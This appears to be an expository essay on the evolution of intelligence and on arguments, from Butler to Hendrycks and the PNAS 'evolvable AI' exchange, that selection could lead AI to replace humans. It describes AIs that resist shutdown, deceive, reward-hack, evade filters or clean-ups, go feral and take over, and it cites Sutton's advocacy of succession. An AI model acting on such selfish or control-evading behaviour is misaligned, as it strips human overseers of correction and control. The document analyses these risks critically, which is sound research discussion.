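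The dates do not determine the number of hard steps either. Hanson calculated that, among planets that produce intelligence, 21% would do so as early as Earth did if there were seven hard steps, and about 20% would do so as late as Earth did if there were only one. Earth's single case is therefore compatible with either number of steps.

Life's early start on Earth can also mislead us about how easily life begins. Fossils in Greenland show that life existed 3.7 billion years ago, at most 700 million years after the oceans formed, which suggests that life starts easily. But if the later steps toward intelligence take a long time, observers will mostly find themselves on planets where life happened to start early. According to *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026), Spiegel and Turner showed that this early start is compatible with life's origin being either almost certain or astronomically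 improbable. Their answer depended mainly on their prior assumptions.

*Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (2025) reduces this dependence by comparing a fast origin directly with a slow one. The Greenland fossils favour a fast origin by odds of 3.8 to 1. If carbon isotopes show that life existed 4.1 billion years ago, the odds rise to 8.7 to 1. A fast origin of life would not tell us whether intelligence was likely to follow. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) treats our late arrival as only weak evidence that life rarely develops intelligence.

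### Waiting for oxygen

Carter dismissed a short average wait partly because he found it hard to think of anything that could have delayed us. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, published in 2025 by the geobiologist Daniel Mills and three colleagues, proposes that a lack of oxygen did. Judging from the highest permanent settlements, people need at least 53% to 59% of today's oxygen level, and open fires need about 88%. The atmosphere has reliably held that much for only about 400 million years, the last 9% of Earth's history. Eukaryotes needed far less, but they probably could not have evolved before oxygen began to accumulate, more than two billion years ago.

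Mills and colleagues also apply Vermeij's point about lost evidence to the hard steps, some of which may have happened more than once. Biologists long thought that eukaryotes had turned free-living photosynthetic bacteria into permanent parts of their cells only once, more than a billion years ago, until they recognised that the amoeba *Paulinella* had done much the same 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know that this had happened twice.

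Mills and colleagues present their account as an alternative to Carter's model, not a refutation. Their account can explain why humans did not appear earlier, but not how likely they were to appear once there was enough oxygen. Suppose suitable conditions last 1.4 billion years, of which 400 million have passed. Intelligence will evolve on about 97% of such planets if the average wait is 400 million years, but on only about one in 700 if the average wait is a trillion years. Yet among the planets where intelligence evolves, it appears about 400 million years in only 1.3 times as often with the short wait as with the long one.

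The best reply to Mills and colleagues is that living things made the oxygen. All of it ultimately depends on a form of photosynthesis that seems to have evolved once, in the ancestors of cyanobacteria. If that innovation was improbable, waiting for oxygen meant waiting for a hard step. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, therefore added environmental delays to Carter's model instead of replacing it. If the delays between steps add up to D, the last step falls on average at

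(nT + D)/(n + 1)

Watson estimates D at about 1.5 billion years, which lowers the best-fitting number of hard steps from four to between two and three. He counts the evolution of humans as a hard step because he sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have evolved at any time in the past 500 million years. His other candidates are oxygen-releasing photosynthesis and, less certainly, the origin of eukaryotes.

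Mills and colleagues can answer that the first cyanobacteria may have outcompeted any organisms that later evolved oxygen-producing photosynthesis. They also argue that once this kind of photosynthesis existed, oxygen levels were probably bound to rise eventually. They accept that if they were not, improbable geological steps would replace the improbable biological ones.

In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson objects that Mills and colleagues' account leaves a coincidence unexplained. The major changes in life's history are roughly evenly spaced, and the gaps are about as long as the time Earth has left. Hard steps would produce this pattern on average. But some researchers counted an event as a hard step only if it fit an even spacing, so their lists were bound to look even. Hard steps should also produce quite irregular gaps on any one planet. With five hard steps in 5.6 billion years,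 the standard deviation of the gaps would typically be about 0.8 billion years, but for the five candidates that Mills and colleagues examined, it is only 0.2 to 0.4 billion.

Uneven spacing would not refute the hard-steps model either. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022), in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, found that hard steps should cluster towards the present if catastrophes harm complex life more than simple life.

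Observing other planets would be a better test. If Mills and colleagues are right, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. Watson predicts that astronomers will almost certainly find no oxygen-rich atmospheres produced by life. Some lifeless planets may also have oxygen, so he recommends looking for oxygen together with gases such as methane, a combination that is hard to maintain without life. Finding many planets with both would be strong evidence that photosynthesis is not a hard step, but it would not show that intelligence usually follows.

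### Octopuses, crows and a single technological species

Other intelligent animals provide evidence about the later part of the route, from simple nervous systems to complex brains. This evidence is largely unaffected by the observer selection effect. Observers will always find intelligence among their own ancestors, but they could exist whether or not it also evolved in octopuses.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use. The ancestors of crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago, and those of elephants about 100 million years ago. A captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Dolphins also evolved complex brains, though they have no hands to make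 things with. Other apes are weaker evidence that intelligence evolves independently, because they share so much of our ancestry.

Birds and mammals seem to have evolved similar brain circuits separately, but partly from inherited components. In 2025, Fernando García-Moreno's group reported in *Science* on the circuits that process sensory information in chicks, geckos and mice. The circuits of birds and mammals work in similar ways, but their neurons form at different times and in different regions of the embryonic brain, which suggests that the two groups evolved their advanced circuits independently. A companion study led by Bastienne Zaremba found that birds share most types of inhibitory neuron, which dampen the activity of other cells, with mammals and reptiles. Many of the birds' excitatory neurons, which stimulate other cells, had diverged.

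All these animals also inherited nerve cells, which Shulman and Bostrom treat as having evolved only once. Convergence among these animals therefore cannot show how likely nerve cells were to evolve, just as the repeated evolution of eyes cannot show how likely light-sensitive cells were to evolve. The common ancestor may also have had some less obvious feature that made large brains possible later.

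Humans are the only living species with cumulative technology, in which each generation improves on the inventions of the last. Crows pass on ways of using tools, but they have not built up anything like human technology. Their methods of solving problems might not work for developing such technology, just as a chess program's methods do not work for most other tasks.

Humans are the only technological species on Earth, but this is weak evidence that the final step to technology was improbable. The first technological species on any planet has no predecessors, and it may prevent others from evolving by taking over their habitats or driving them extinct. Researchers still debate whether modern humans did this to the Neanderthals. Convergence makes it likely that animals with nervous systems will evolve advanced problem-solving, given enough time on a planet like Earth, but the odds of a technological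 species remain unknown.

### What evolution's success shows about building intelligence

Some philosophers and technologists, including David Chalmers and Hans Moravec, have used human evolution to argue that engineers could build human-level artificial intelligence. They reasoned that if a blind process produced intelligence, people should be able to do so too. Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that this assumes intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve. Even if intelligence evolved on only one life-bearing planet in 10^1000, everyone who considered the argument would live on a planet where it had.

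How much this objection matters depends on an unsettled question about probability. Suppose a fair coin toss determines whether ten people exist (heads) or a thousand (tails), each in a numbered room. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms.

Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were picked at random from all the people who exist. If you learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms, heads becomes 100 times as likely as tails, because heads guarantees you one of those rooms and tails gives you a 1% chance. The self-indication assumption adds that your existence is evidence for hypotheses in which more people exist. This makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you learn your room number, so the two effects cancel out.

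The self-indication assumption strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be far more observers like us. This could outweigh almost any biological evidence to the contrary, and Shulman and Bostrom recognise that some people will find that objectionable. Under the self-sampling assumption alone, we cannot infer from our existence whether intelligence evolves easily, so the evidence has to come from convergence and timing.

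They conclude that this evidence gives the engineering argument moderate support. Octopuses and crows are evidence that evolving fairly complex brains from simple nervous systems is not extremely difficult. Under the hard-steps model, it is also very unlikely that more than one hard step occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. But there could be a hidden difficulty if nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets and usually take a form that cannot develop into human-level intelligence. This would make intelligence rare without changing when the evolutionary steps happened on the planets where it did evolve.

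Shulman and Bostrom also considered whether engineers could rerun evolution on computers. They estimated that simulating a billion years of animal nervous systems within one year would take 10^31 to 10^44 calculations per second, compared with 10^16 for the fastest supercomputer of 2012. Engineers could greatly reduce the computation needed by selecting directly for intelligence, but nobody knew whether the reduction would be by a factor of 10^5 or 10^25.

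AI developers have since made rapid progress by training neural networks instead of replaying animal evolution. Their results are more direct evidence of how hard intelligence is to build, but not of how likely it was to evolve. Engineers can keep working towards intelligence for decades, whereas natural selection favours it only when its benefits to survival or reproduction outweigh its drawbacks, such as the energy a large brain uses.

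## The claim that evolution requires AI to replace humans, 1863 to 2023

Hans Moravec, who argued from evolution that engineers could build human-level intelligence, also expected such machines to take over from humanity. The idea is older than computers, and its advocates have disagreed about how certain the outcome is and whether to welcome it. Some predicted only that humans would lose their dominance, not that they would die out.

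### Butler's two answers

In June 1863, Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer who later became a novelist, published a letter called *Darwin Among the Machines* in the Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. Darwin had published *On the Origin of Species* less than four years earlier. Butler traced the descent of machines from the lever to the steamship and wrote that usefulness to people had done for machines what natural selection does for animals and plants.

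Butler expected machines to become humanity's successors and called their supremacy "simply a question of time". People would survive as domesticated animals, and the machines would treat them well because machines needed people to feed, repair and reproduce them. He saw that this protection would last only until machines could reproduce without help, which people were already trying to make possible. He ended by calling for the destruction of every machine, though it is hard to tell how seriously he meant it.

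Two years later, Butler argued the opposite in the same newspaper. In an article reprinted in *Canterbury Pieces* (1914), he called it a mistake to expect the machines' "final triumph over mankind". He described machines as extra limbs that people add to their bodies. He called a train a foot that 500 passengers share, and an umbrella an organ for keeping dry. He argued that natural selection had preserved these limbs as part of human society.

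Both articles start from the rapid improvement of machines but differ on what is competing. If machines compete with people, better machines threaten human supremacy, but if people equipped with machines compete with other people, better machines strengthen their owners. Progress in machinery was compatible with both views, so it could not show which was right.

### Moravec and Sutton

Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, based his version on culture. People inherit genes, but they also learn from speech, books and computers, and this cultural inheritance changes much faster. In *Mind Children* (1988), he argued that culture still depended on human bodies, but that machines would sooner or later maintain, reproduce and improve themselves. Human DNA would then have "lost the evolutionary race", an outcome he looked forward to.

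Moravec's version of the claim did not require people to die out. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he suggested that industry could move into space, where resources are greater, and leave Earth as a nature preserve. In *Robot* (1999), he predicted that machines would surpass people by 2050 and welcomed them as humanity's evolutionary heirs. According to *The Futurist* (1999), he imagined a long and comfortable retirement for humanity, perhaps as pets.

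Moravec also described how people might lose control. In *Superhumanism*, a 1995 profile, Platt reports that Moravec expected robot-run companies to set up self-replicating colonies in space. If a company went out of business, nobody would supervise its colony, and competition between such colonies would turn all the nearby material into machines. When Platt objected that the system seemed unstable, Moravec agreed and said that everything would depend on how people created it. This answer is hard to reconcile with the idea that evolution has already settled the outcome.

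Case (2000) remarked in *Progress in Robotics*, a review of Moravec's *Robot*, that the history of AI offered little support for the book's thesis. AI has since come much closer to the abilities Moravec predicted. But these abilities don't establish that AI will replace humans, because a machine can outperform people without displacing them.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which AI systems learn from rewards, goes further than Moravec and calls succession inevitable. Rifat, in *What is the future of AI alignment?*, reports that Sutton told a Toronto conference in 2023 that people should not resist the rise of AI, and that AIs might eventually become our successors. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton set out his reasoning in four steps:

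1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single, dominant view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will inevitably gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that succession to AI "or augmented humans" is inevitable. He encouraged people to think positively about it, though he accepted that the results could be bad. According to the abstract of his 2026 talk *The future of AI*, he still thinks people can view AI as the inevitable next step in the development of the universe.

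The argument depends mostly on its fourth step, which Sutton asserted without defending. The step resembles the old assumption that better-designed groups of animals drive out worse ones, but palaeontologists have found few clear cases of this. Gaining power also does not mean gaining all of it. Many less intelligent species survive alongside humans. At the Toronto conference, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google went further and said that history contains virtually no instances of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. This is too strong, since people hunted New Zealand's moas to extinction.

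The first step explains why nobody could stop succession today, but countries might still learn to cooperate. Sutton's conclusion also includes augmented humans, so it would be true even if Butler's second article were right and people with better machines remained in charge.

Sutton's argument also relies less on natural selection than it may seem. He expects AIs to design other AIs instead of copying themselves, and he regards this change from replication to design as a major event in the history of the universe. Natural selection requires later versions to resemble earlier ones, but a designer can start from scratch.

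### Hendrycks's argument

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, made a more detailed evolutionary argument, though he wants to prevent AI from replacing humans. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) begins with Richard Lewontin's version of the usual three conditions for natural selection: variation, inheritance and differences in fitness.

AIs seem to meet all three conditions. Companies build systems with different goals and abilities. Developers copy, modify and imitate earlier systems, and even a model trained from scratch usually reuses successful designs and data. Users adopt some systems far more widely than others. Hendrycks compares this to web browsers, where Google Chrome spread while users abandoned Internet Explorer.

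Meeting the conditions shows that selection will have some effect, but not how strong it will be or which traits it will favour. To extend natural selection beyond biology, Hendrycks appeals to an equation by George Price, who also helped to introduce the evolutionarily stable strategy:

change in average trait = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is an individual's trait, w is the number of copies it leaves, w̄ is the average of w, and Δz is the difference between the individual's trait and that of its copies. The first term is the effect of selection, and the second is the effect of changes during copying.

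Suppose half the AIs in a population will break rules when it benefits them and half never will. If the rule-breakers leave an average of 1.1 copies each and the others 0.9, selection raises the share of rule-breakers from 50% to 55%. If developers also retrain the new copies and remove the trait from one rule-breaker in ten, the share falls to 49.5%. Price's equation holds in both cases, so we cannot use it to predict which will happen. In lecture slides on the same argument, Hendrycks says the danger is a matter of degree and depends on how much competition and variation there is, and he expects plenty of both.

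Hendrycks next argues that selection favours selfish AIs. He defines selfishness as behaviour that helps an AI's own information to spread, often at the expense of others, whether or not the AI intends it. An AI instructed never to break the law has fewer options than one instructed not to get caught, so it may earn less for its owner. An AI that is hard to switch off will tend to outlast one that is easy to switch off, and an AI that only appears useful may sell as well as one that is useful.

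This definition is broad. Hendrycks writes that an AI often behaves selfishly when it automates a task and leaves someone without a job. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, also counts AIs as selfish if they help people build more intelligent but less interpretable AIs. Many AIs that are selfish in this sense would be popular because they worked well. Selection for selfishness therefore need not produce AIs hostile to people.

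Animals often help one another, so Hendrycks considers whether selection might instead favour AIs that help people. Animals can benefit from returning favours, but he thinks people will eventually have little to offer an advanced AI. Animals also help their relatives. Selection favours such help when

rb > c

where r is the relatedness between helper and recipient, b is the benefit to the recipient and c is the cost to the helper. Between an AI and a person, r is practically zero, so even a small cost is too much. Hendrycks adds that groups made up entirely of AIs may outcompete groups that include people. AIs might discover moral truths by reasoning, but those truths might not favour people, and the AIs might not act on them.

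These points remove reasons for AIs to help people without giving them a reason to do harm. Hendrycks expects the harm to come from competition between companies and between countries. Each would hand more decisions to AI for fear of losing to rivals that did, and would stop checking the results after months without a mistake. Computer chips operate at least a million times faster than neurons, so an AI might do 11 days' worth of human thinking in one second. Once AIs developed the next AIs, people would lose their influence over which traits spread. Hendrycks compares the position people could end up in to that of tigers and gorillas, whose survival now depends on a more intelligent species.

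He leaves this result open. He writes that AIs will at some point be fitter than humans, but says only that this "could prove catastrophic". He allows that altruistic AIs might be the fittest, or that people might always control which AIs are fittest, though he thinks both are unlikely by default. His slides use the word "inevitable" for a narrower claim, that natural selection will cause some misalignment, meaning that AIs will not behave entirely as people intend.

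Much of the paper is about countermeasures. Hendrycks proposes better training objectives, tools for inspecting and constraining what happens inside an AI, alliances of AIs that restrain dangerous ones, and government regulation. He thinks each has weaknesses and recommends combining them. He also writes that unprecedented global coordination could prevent competitive struggles and "thwart natural selection".

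Hendrycks criticises Sutton and the Google co-founder Larry Page for welcoming the replacement of humans by AI, and argues that people who welcome it often confuse evolution with progress. Even if replacement were inevitable, that would not make it good, just as the certainty of death does not make death good.

### Cowen's request for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen replied in April 2023 with *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* on his blog, Marginal Revolution. He noted that Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80% and asked why Hendrycks had so much confidence in a verbal argument. Evolutionary biology and economics have many formal models, and Cowen wanted one that included two simple features of the situation.

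The first was human choice. People use and recommend the AIs they like, so AIs should evolve to please them, at least for a time. Cowen doubted that most people want ruthless assistants, since most employers do not look for ruthless employees. Others have developed this point by comparing AIs to domesticated animals.

The second was the contract between a principal and an agent, in which one party hires another that has different aims. If the agent does not mind risk, the principal can charge it a fixed fee and let it keep everything it earns. Any laziness then reduces only the agent's own income, so it will work as hard as the principal could reasonably want. An agent that dislikes risk will want some protection from bad luck, and this protection weakens its incentive to work. Cowen expected such an AI to shirk too much but still do a fair amount of work in many cases. He added that if AIs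 shirked altogether, people might stop investing in them.

Hendrycks had discussed incentives, though without a model. One of his examples is an AI trained to score points in a boat-racing game. It circled the same three targets and never finished the course. An AI may likewise please its users without serving their interests. Contracts also require people to judge the AI's work and control something it seeks, and both may become harder as AIs improve. Cowen limited both of his points to the early stages of AI evolution.

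These replies do not answer his main objection. Hendrycks describes a series of pressures that could lead AI to displace humans, but not how strong each is, how long it lasts, or how it interacts with opposing pressures. Gould and Lewontin had made a similar complaint about adaptive explanations.

### From an advantage to a takeover

Even a very simple model shows how much depends on these details. Suppose that one type makes up 1% of a population and leaves 5% more copies per generation than the other type. If p is its share after t generations, then

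p/(1 − p) = 1/99 × 1.05^t

To reach 99%, the ratio on the left must rise from 1/99 to 99, a factor of 9,801. This takes ln 9,801/ln 1.05, or about 188 generations. At one generation a month, the takeover lasts almost 16 years. A small advantage therefore lets one type replace the other almost completely, as long as the advantage stays the same.

Now suppose that the advantage shrinks as the type becomes more common, and disappears at a share of 60%:

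advantage = 0.05 × (1 − p/0.6)

| Generation | Share with a constant advantage | Share with a shrinking advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 50 | 10% | 9% |
| 100 | 57% | 34% |
| 188 | 99% | 56% |
| 300 | More than 99.9% | Just under 60% |

With a shrinking advantage, the type's share levels off at 60%, because above that its advantage would be negative and the other type would recover. Selection favours the same type at the start whether or not the advantage shrinks, and after 50 generations an observer could hardly tell the two cases apart. An observer who predicted a complete takeover from the early trend would be right if the advantage stayed constant but badly wrong if it shrank.

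The stick insect *Timema* may be an example from nature. The advantage of AIs might shrink if they first took over the tasks they did best and gained less from each further task. It might also grow if more AIs led to faster improvement in AI, and the takeover would then be quicker than if the advantage stayed constant. Showing that selection favours AIs today does not settle which will happen.

Humanity's share of a combined population of people and AIs could fall without the number of people falling. If there are always eight billion people, they make up 99% of the combined population when there are 81 million AIs and 1% when there are 792 billion. Population share is also a poor measure of power, since chickens outnumber people but have no power over them.

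If AIs do not attack people, human numbers will fall only if the two compete for something limited that people need. A variation on the competition model that Sepkoski and colleagues applied to bryozoans can represent this. Let H be the number of people and A the number of AIs. The number of people changes at the rate

rH[1 − (H + αA)/K]

where r is the human growth rate when resources are plentiful, K is the number of people the resources could support without AIs, and α is the amount of those resources that one AI uses compared with one person. The human population stops changing when H = K − αA.

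If K is 10 billion and there are 100 billion AIs, the final human population depends on α. It is 10 billion if AIs use none of the resources that people need, 9 billion if each AI uses 1% as much of them as a person does, and zero if each uses 10% as much. AIs could also raise K, for example by helping people grow more food.

Moravec's predictions include robots that mine asteroids and leave Earth alone, which would take almost nothing that people need. They also include a swarm of machines that captures the sunlight on its way to Earth, which could leave people with no food even if the swarm had no interest in harming them.

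### What a forecast of replacement must specify

To turn the claim that selection favours AIs into a forecast that they will replace people, a forecaster needs to specify four things:

- The unit that selection acts on. If companies that use AI outcompete companies that do not, the winners may still belong to people. Butler reached opposite conclusions by treating machines first as rivals and then as limbs.
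- The resource in dispute. An AI that takes someone's job has not taken the land that grows their food, although the person may need another source of income to buy it. Control over decisions is different again, because people could lose it without any fall in their numbers.
- The stability of the advantage. In the model, a 5% advantage has to last for nearly 200 generations. Even a lasting advantage may not eliminate a rival, as in the case of the bryozoans.
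- Who sets the advantage. Buyers, developers and governments now have a large influence on which AIs spread. Hendrycks expects AIs to take over this role, and the forecast then depends on when that happens and whether people allow it.

Hendrycks says most about the last of these, and his countermeasures are mostly meant to keep the decision with humans. He does not estimate how large the advantage of selfish AIs would be or how long it would last. Sutton mentions resources and power in his four steps but does not say which resources AIs and people would compete for, or why people could not keep enough of them to live on.

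## Whether AI systems evolve like wild or like bred organisms

Hendrycks's argument depends heavily on who decides which AIs get copied. In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied that people decide, much as breeders decide which dogs have puppies. They accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. But dog breeding meets them too, and it has produced many gentle and obedient dogs, so meeting the conditions is not by itself a reason to expect selfish AIs.

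### Degrees of Darwinian evolution

Boudry and Friederich use the idea of a "Darwinian space", which Godfrey-Smith developed in 2009. Each dimension is a property that an evolving population can have to a greater or lesser degree, such as how accurately its members copy themselves, how smooth their fitness landscape is, or how far their success depends on their own features instead of luck. Populations in one corner evolve much as Darwin described, while others barely count as Darwinian. Most computer viruses, for example, copy themselves but never produce new variants, and empires can outgrow their rivals without having anything like offspring.

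AI development differs from evolution in the wild in several ways. Animals inherit nearly all their genes from their parents, but an AI developer can borrow from many earlier systems at once, including competitors' systems. Wild populations mostly evolve through small changes, whereas engineers can replace an entire design. Boudry and Friederich give most weight to the fact that intelligent agents can direct AI development by choosing both which changes to try and which results to keep. The choice of what to keep matters more. A breeder who keeps only gentle dogs will get a gentler breed even though the mutations are random.

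People may eventually let AIs design their own successors but still decide which systems receive computing power. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models this arrangement, in which people's allocation of computing power determines which lineages grow.

### Breeding and going feral

Biologists most often call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test, because most of them choose their own mates. Dog owners often kill aggressive animals or prevent them from breeding, so aggression, which might help a wild animal, can leave a dog without offspring. Boudry and Friederich consider today's AIs domesticated, since developers decide which models to build and release. They stress that domestication does not make AIs safe. Some breeders want vicious dogs, and an army could select AIs for their ability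 to kill.

Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of changing the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument. He used Lewontin's broad definition to show that AIs undergo selection, then predicted that they would be selfish based on how selection works in the wild, where nobody chooses which organisms reproduce. Hendrycks considered the difference between natural and artificial selection theoretically unimportant. Price's equation applies equally to both, but to predict which trait will spread under artificial selection, we need to know what the selectors want.

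Hendrycks can answer that competition leaves developers little choice. Boudry and Friederich point out that aviation and nuclear power became safer despite competition. Passengers care about safety, and Pan Am went bankrupt partly because of the legal costs of its security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing. This kind of pressure works best when failures are obvious and the company responsible has to pay for them. If an AI misled its users without their noticing, its maker might face no scandal or penalty.

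Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case, in which AIs go feral as domestic animals do when they escape and breed without human control. If AIs copied themselves without supervision, varied, and competed for computing time or money, selection could make them selfish and aggressive, and human societies would be in grave danger. Boudry and Friederich add that intelligent AIs might plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection. That would be less Darwinian but not necessarily safer, because the AIs would choose their successors by their own standards.

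### Evolvable AI

In April 2026 the virus evolution researcher Viktor Müller, the AI researcher Luc Steels and the theoretical biologist Eörs Szathmáry warned in the journal PNAS that AI development may be moving towards this feral state. In *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, they ask when AI becomes "evolvable", meaning that its components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution.

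*Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, from The Brighter Side of News, explains that the basic requirements for evolution are units of information that multiply, pass on their features, vary, and succeed or fail because of those features. Müller and colleagues distinguish two settings in which this can happen. In a breeder scenario, people decide what counts as success and control reproduction, as developers already do when they generate many versions of a prompt, test them, and vary the best ones. In an ecosystem scenario, success means surviving and spreading in an open environment.

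More than 30 years ago, the biologist Tom Ray created Tierra, a small digital ecosystem. Its programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time, and Ray set no goal for them. Some evolved into parasites that saved effort by using their neighbours' copying instructions. Their hosts evolved resistance, and other programs then exploited the parasites. Cooperative programs also appeared, followed by cheats that exploited them. Tierra supports the claim that selfish behaviour can evolve without intelligence or intent, although its programs never left their enclosed environment.

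Müller and colleagues think that breeding AI could also undermine human control. Developers select AIs for cognitive ability, which may help the AIs evade control, whereas breeding cows to give more milk doesn't make them better at escaping from farmers. Even unintelligent organisms can manipulate cleverer ones, as the rabies virus does when it changes mammals' behaviour in ways that help it spread.

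Imperfect control may make matters worse by favouring whatever escapes it. Suppose a self-copying program multiplies twentyfold between clean-ups, each of which deletes 99% of ordinary copies but only 90% of a resistant variant. Each round, ordinary copies fall to a fifth of their previous number while resistant copies double. A population that starts with a million ordinary copies and 100 resistant ones has 1,600 of each after four rounds. The total has fallen by more than 99%, so the clean-up seems to be working, but the population grows from then on. Without any resistant copies, the program would have disappeared in about nine rounds.

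AIs could also evolve faster than organisms because they can inherit acquired traits, as the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck thought organisms did. A blacksmith's children don't inherit the strength their parent gained at work, but developers can copy what one AI has learned into its successors. They can also merge parts of different models, much as bacteria pick up resistance genes from unrelated bacteria. An AI that writes code might search for useful changes instead of relying on random mutations. Boudry and Friederich treat such borrowing and planning as reasons to call AI evolution less Darwinian, while Müller and colleagues treat them as reasons to fear it. Both can be right, because the same differences from wild evolution could make AI evolution more dangerous.

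Szathmáry and Maynard Smith argued in 1995 that life's complexity grew through a few major transitions in how life stores and transmits information, such as the origin of multicellular organisms. Müller and colleagues suggest that evolvable AI could be another. Szathmáry warns that AI may "replace or at least dominate humans" in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from his institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. The paper is more cautious. In it, according to The Brighter Side of News, Müller and colleagues acknowledge that people still maintain AI systems and that deployment rules still prevent open-ended evolution.

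### The exchange between Boudry and the PNAS authors

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replied that Müller and colleagues had exaggerated how close this danger is. PNAS published a shorter version as a commentary, and the three researchers answered it in July 2026. Boudry then responded in another essay. Both sides agree that AIs evolving freely in the open would be dangerous.

One disagreement is about what happens when many people select AIs. Anyone can copy and alter an open-weight model, whose parameters are public. Müller and colleagues argue that users may then favour AIs that hold people's attention or evade filters, even if the original developer selected for obedience. Boudry answers that crops and dogs also had thousands of independent breeders, and that people with different aims are less likely to produce one dominant type. He compares an AI bred to hold attention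 to an addictive cigarette, whose harm comes from human motives. But people can also change a breed without intending to, which Darwin called "unconscious selection", and scattered breeders may find it hard to act together to stop a harmful trend.

Boudry also doubts that greater ability makes AIs harder to control. He points out that programmers have made chess programs stronger for decades without the programs trying to escape. The example is weak because chess programs have a very narrow task. He and Friederich had themselves written that such programs have no awareness of their own situation, and that developers have strong incentives to build AIs that are aware of theirs.

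Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that because AI systems are opaque, developers increasingly have to judge them by their behaviour, as breeders judge animals, and so may miss rare but catastrophic faults. If an AI fails disastrously once in 100,000 uses, ten thousand tests would miss the fault about 90% of the time, yet 100 million uses would trigger it about a thousand times. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry concedes some risk but replies that breeders worked for millennia without any knowledge of genetics. That history shows that people can direct selection without understanding the mechanism, but it doesn't solve the problem of rare failures.

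Müller and colleagues also think deception is dangerous whether it evolves or emerges from training, because it can give an AI leverage over people. Boudry replies that language models only appear to deceive. They learn from human writing, so a model given a story about a rogue AI will write like one, just as it will write declarations of love when given a romance. A language model has no stake in the result, unlike an animal that may gain food or offspring by deceiving. He adds that developers retrain models that behave deceptively, so the behaviour puts a model at a disadvantage.

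An AI without interests of its own can still mislead people, and Boudry accepts that even the appearance of deception can be worrying. Retraining acts only on the deception that developers detect, so it might favour deception that is harder to notice, just as incomplete clean-ups favour resistant programs.

The two sides also interpret self-improving AI differently. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, AI agents rewrite their own code, and a program tests the new versions on coding tasks. Müller and colleagues see this as a step towards an ecosystem, whereas Boudry calls it breeding because people chose the tests that largely determine which agents leave descendants. In their PNAS paper, Müller and colleagues asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 had a long history of selection in wild animals. Müller and colleagues replied that they had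 meant that regulators knew the routes to new animal-borne diseases and could have restricted them. Boudry doubts that anyone knew all the routes.

If some AIs did go feral, Boudry expects a long arms race rather than the end of humanity. Security experts have contained computer viruses for decades, and parasites rarely eliminate their hosts. But most computer viruses don't evolve, so they are a poor guide to how evolving programs would behave. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research adds that AIs could do harm without attacking anyone, by diverting resources that people need to survive. Boudry admits that people drove several large animal species to extinction, but notes that feral AIs would have to compete with AIs still under human control.

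### What selection acts on

Boudry supports his view of deception by citing the engineer Eric Drexler. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, Drexler (2025) points out that every intelligence people had known before AI came from biological evolution, and that this shaped their intuitions about intelligence. Boudry quotes him as saying that selection in machine learning acts on "parameters, architectures, and training procedures" rather than on whole systems trying to survive.

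Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to improve its score on some task. A change that made the model resist being switched off would have no advantage in training unless it also improved the score. Drexler also notes that many AI products combine several models, and each may run only briefly for one job. Such a product may contain no lasting individual whose survival selection could favour.

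Selection can act on AI systems during training and also after release, when users copy some systems and abandon others. Some agents now keep memories and revise their own instructions while they work. If their copies inherited these changes, selection could begin to act on whole agents.

In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), the microbiologist Paul Rainey considers whether selection could act on people and AIs together. Separate organisms have merged before. For example, two microbes formed the first eukaryotic cell, and their descendants came to reproduce as one. Rainey argues that outside conditions can start such a merger by making separate partners reproduce as a group.

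In an experiment that Rainey describes, researchers put red and green bacteria together in 60 small wells. Every 48 hours, they kept the 30 communities with the most even mixture and used each to start two new ones. The communities selected this way still contained both colours after 35 rounds. When the researchers chose communities at random instead, the faster-growing green bacteria took over every one.

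Something similar could happen to people if a society required parents to copy the contents of their AI devices to their children's. If some devices helped their owners raise more children, those pairings of person and AI would become more common, and people and AI might grow more dependent on each other. The AI would then spread through human reproduction, so an AI that replaced people would lose its means of spreading. This resembles Butler's idea of machines as extra limbs.

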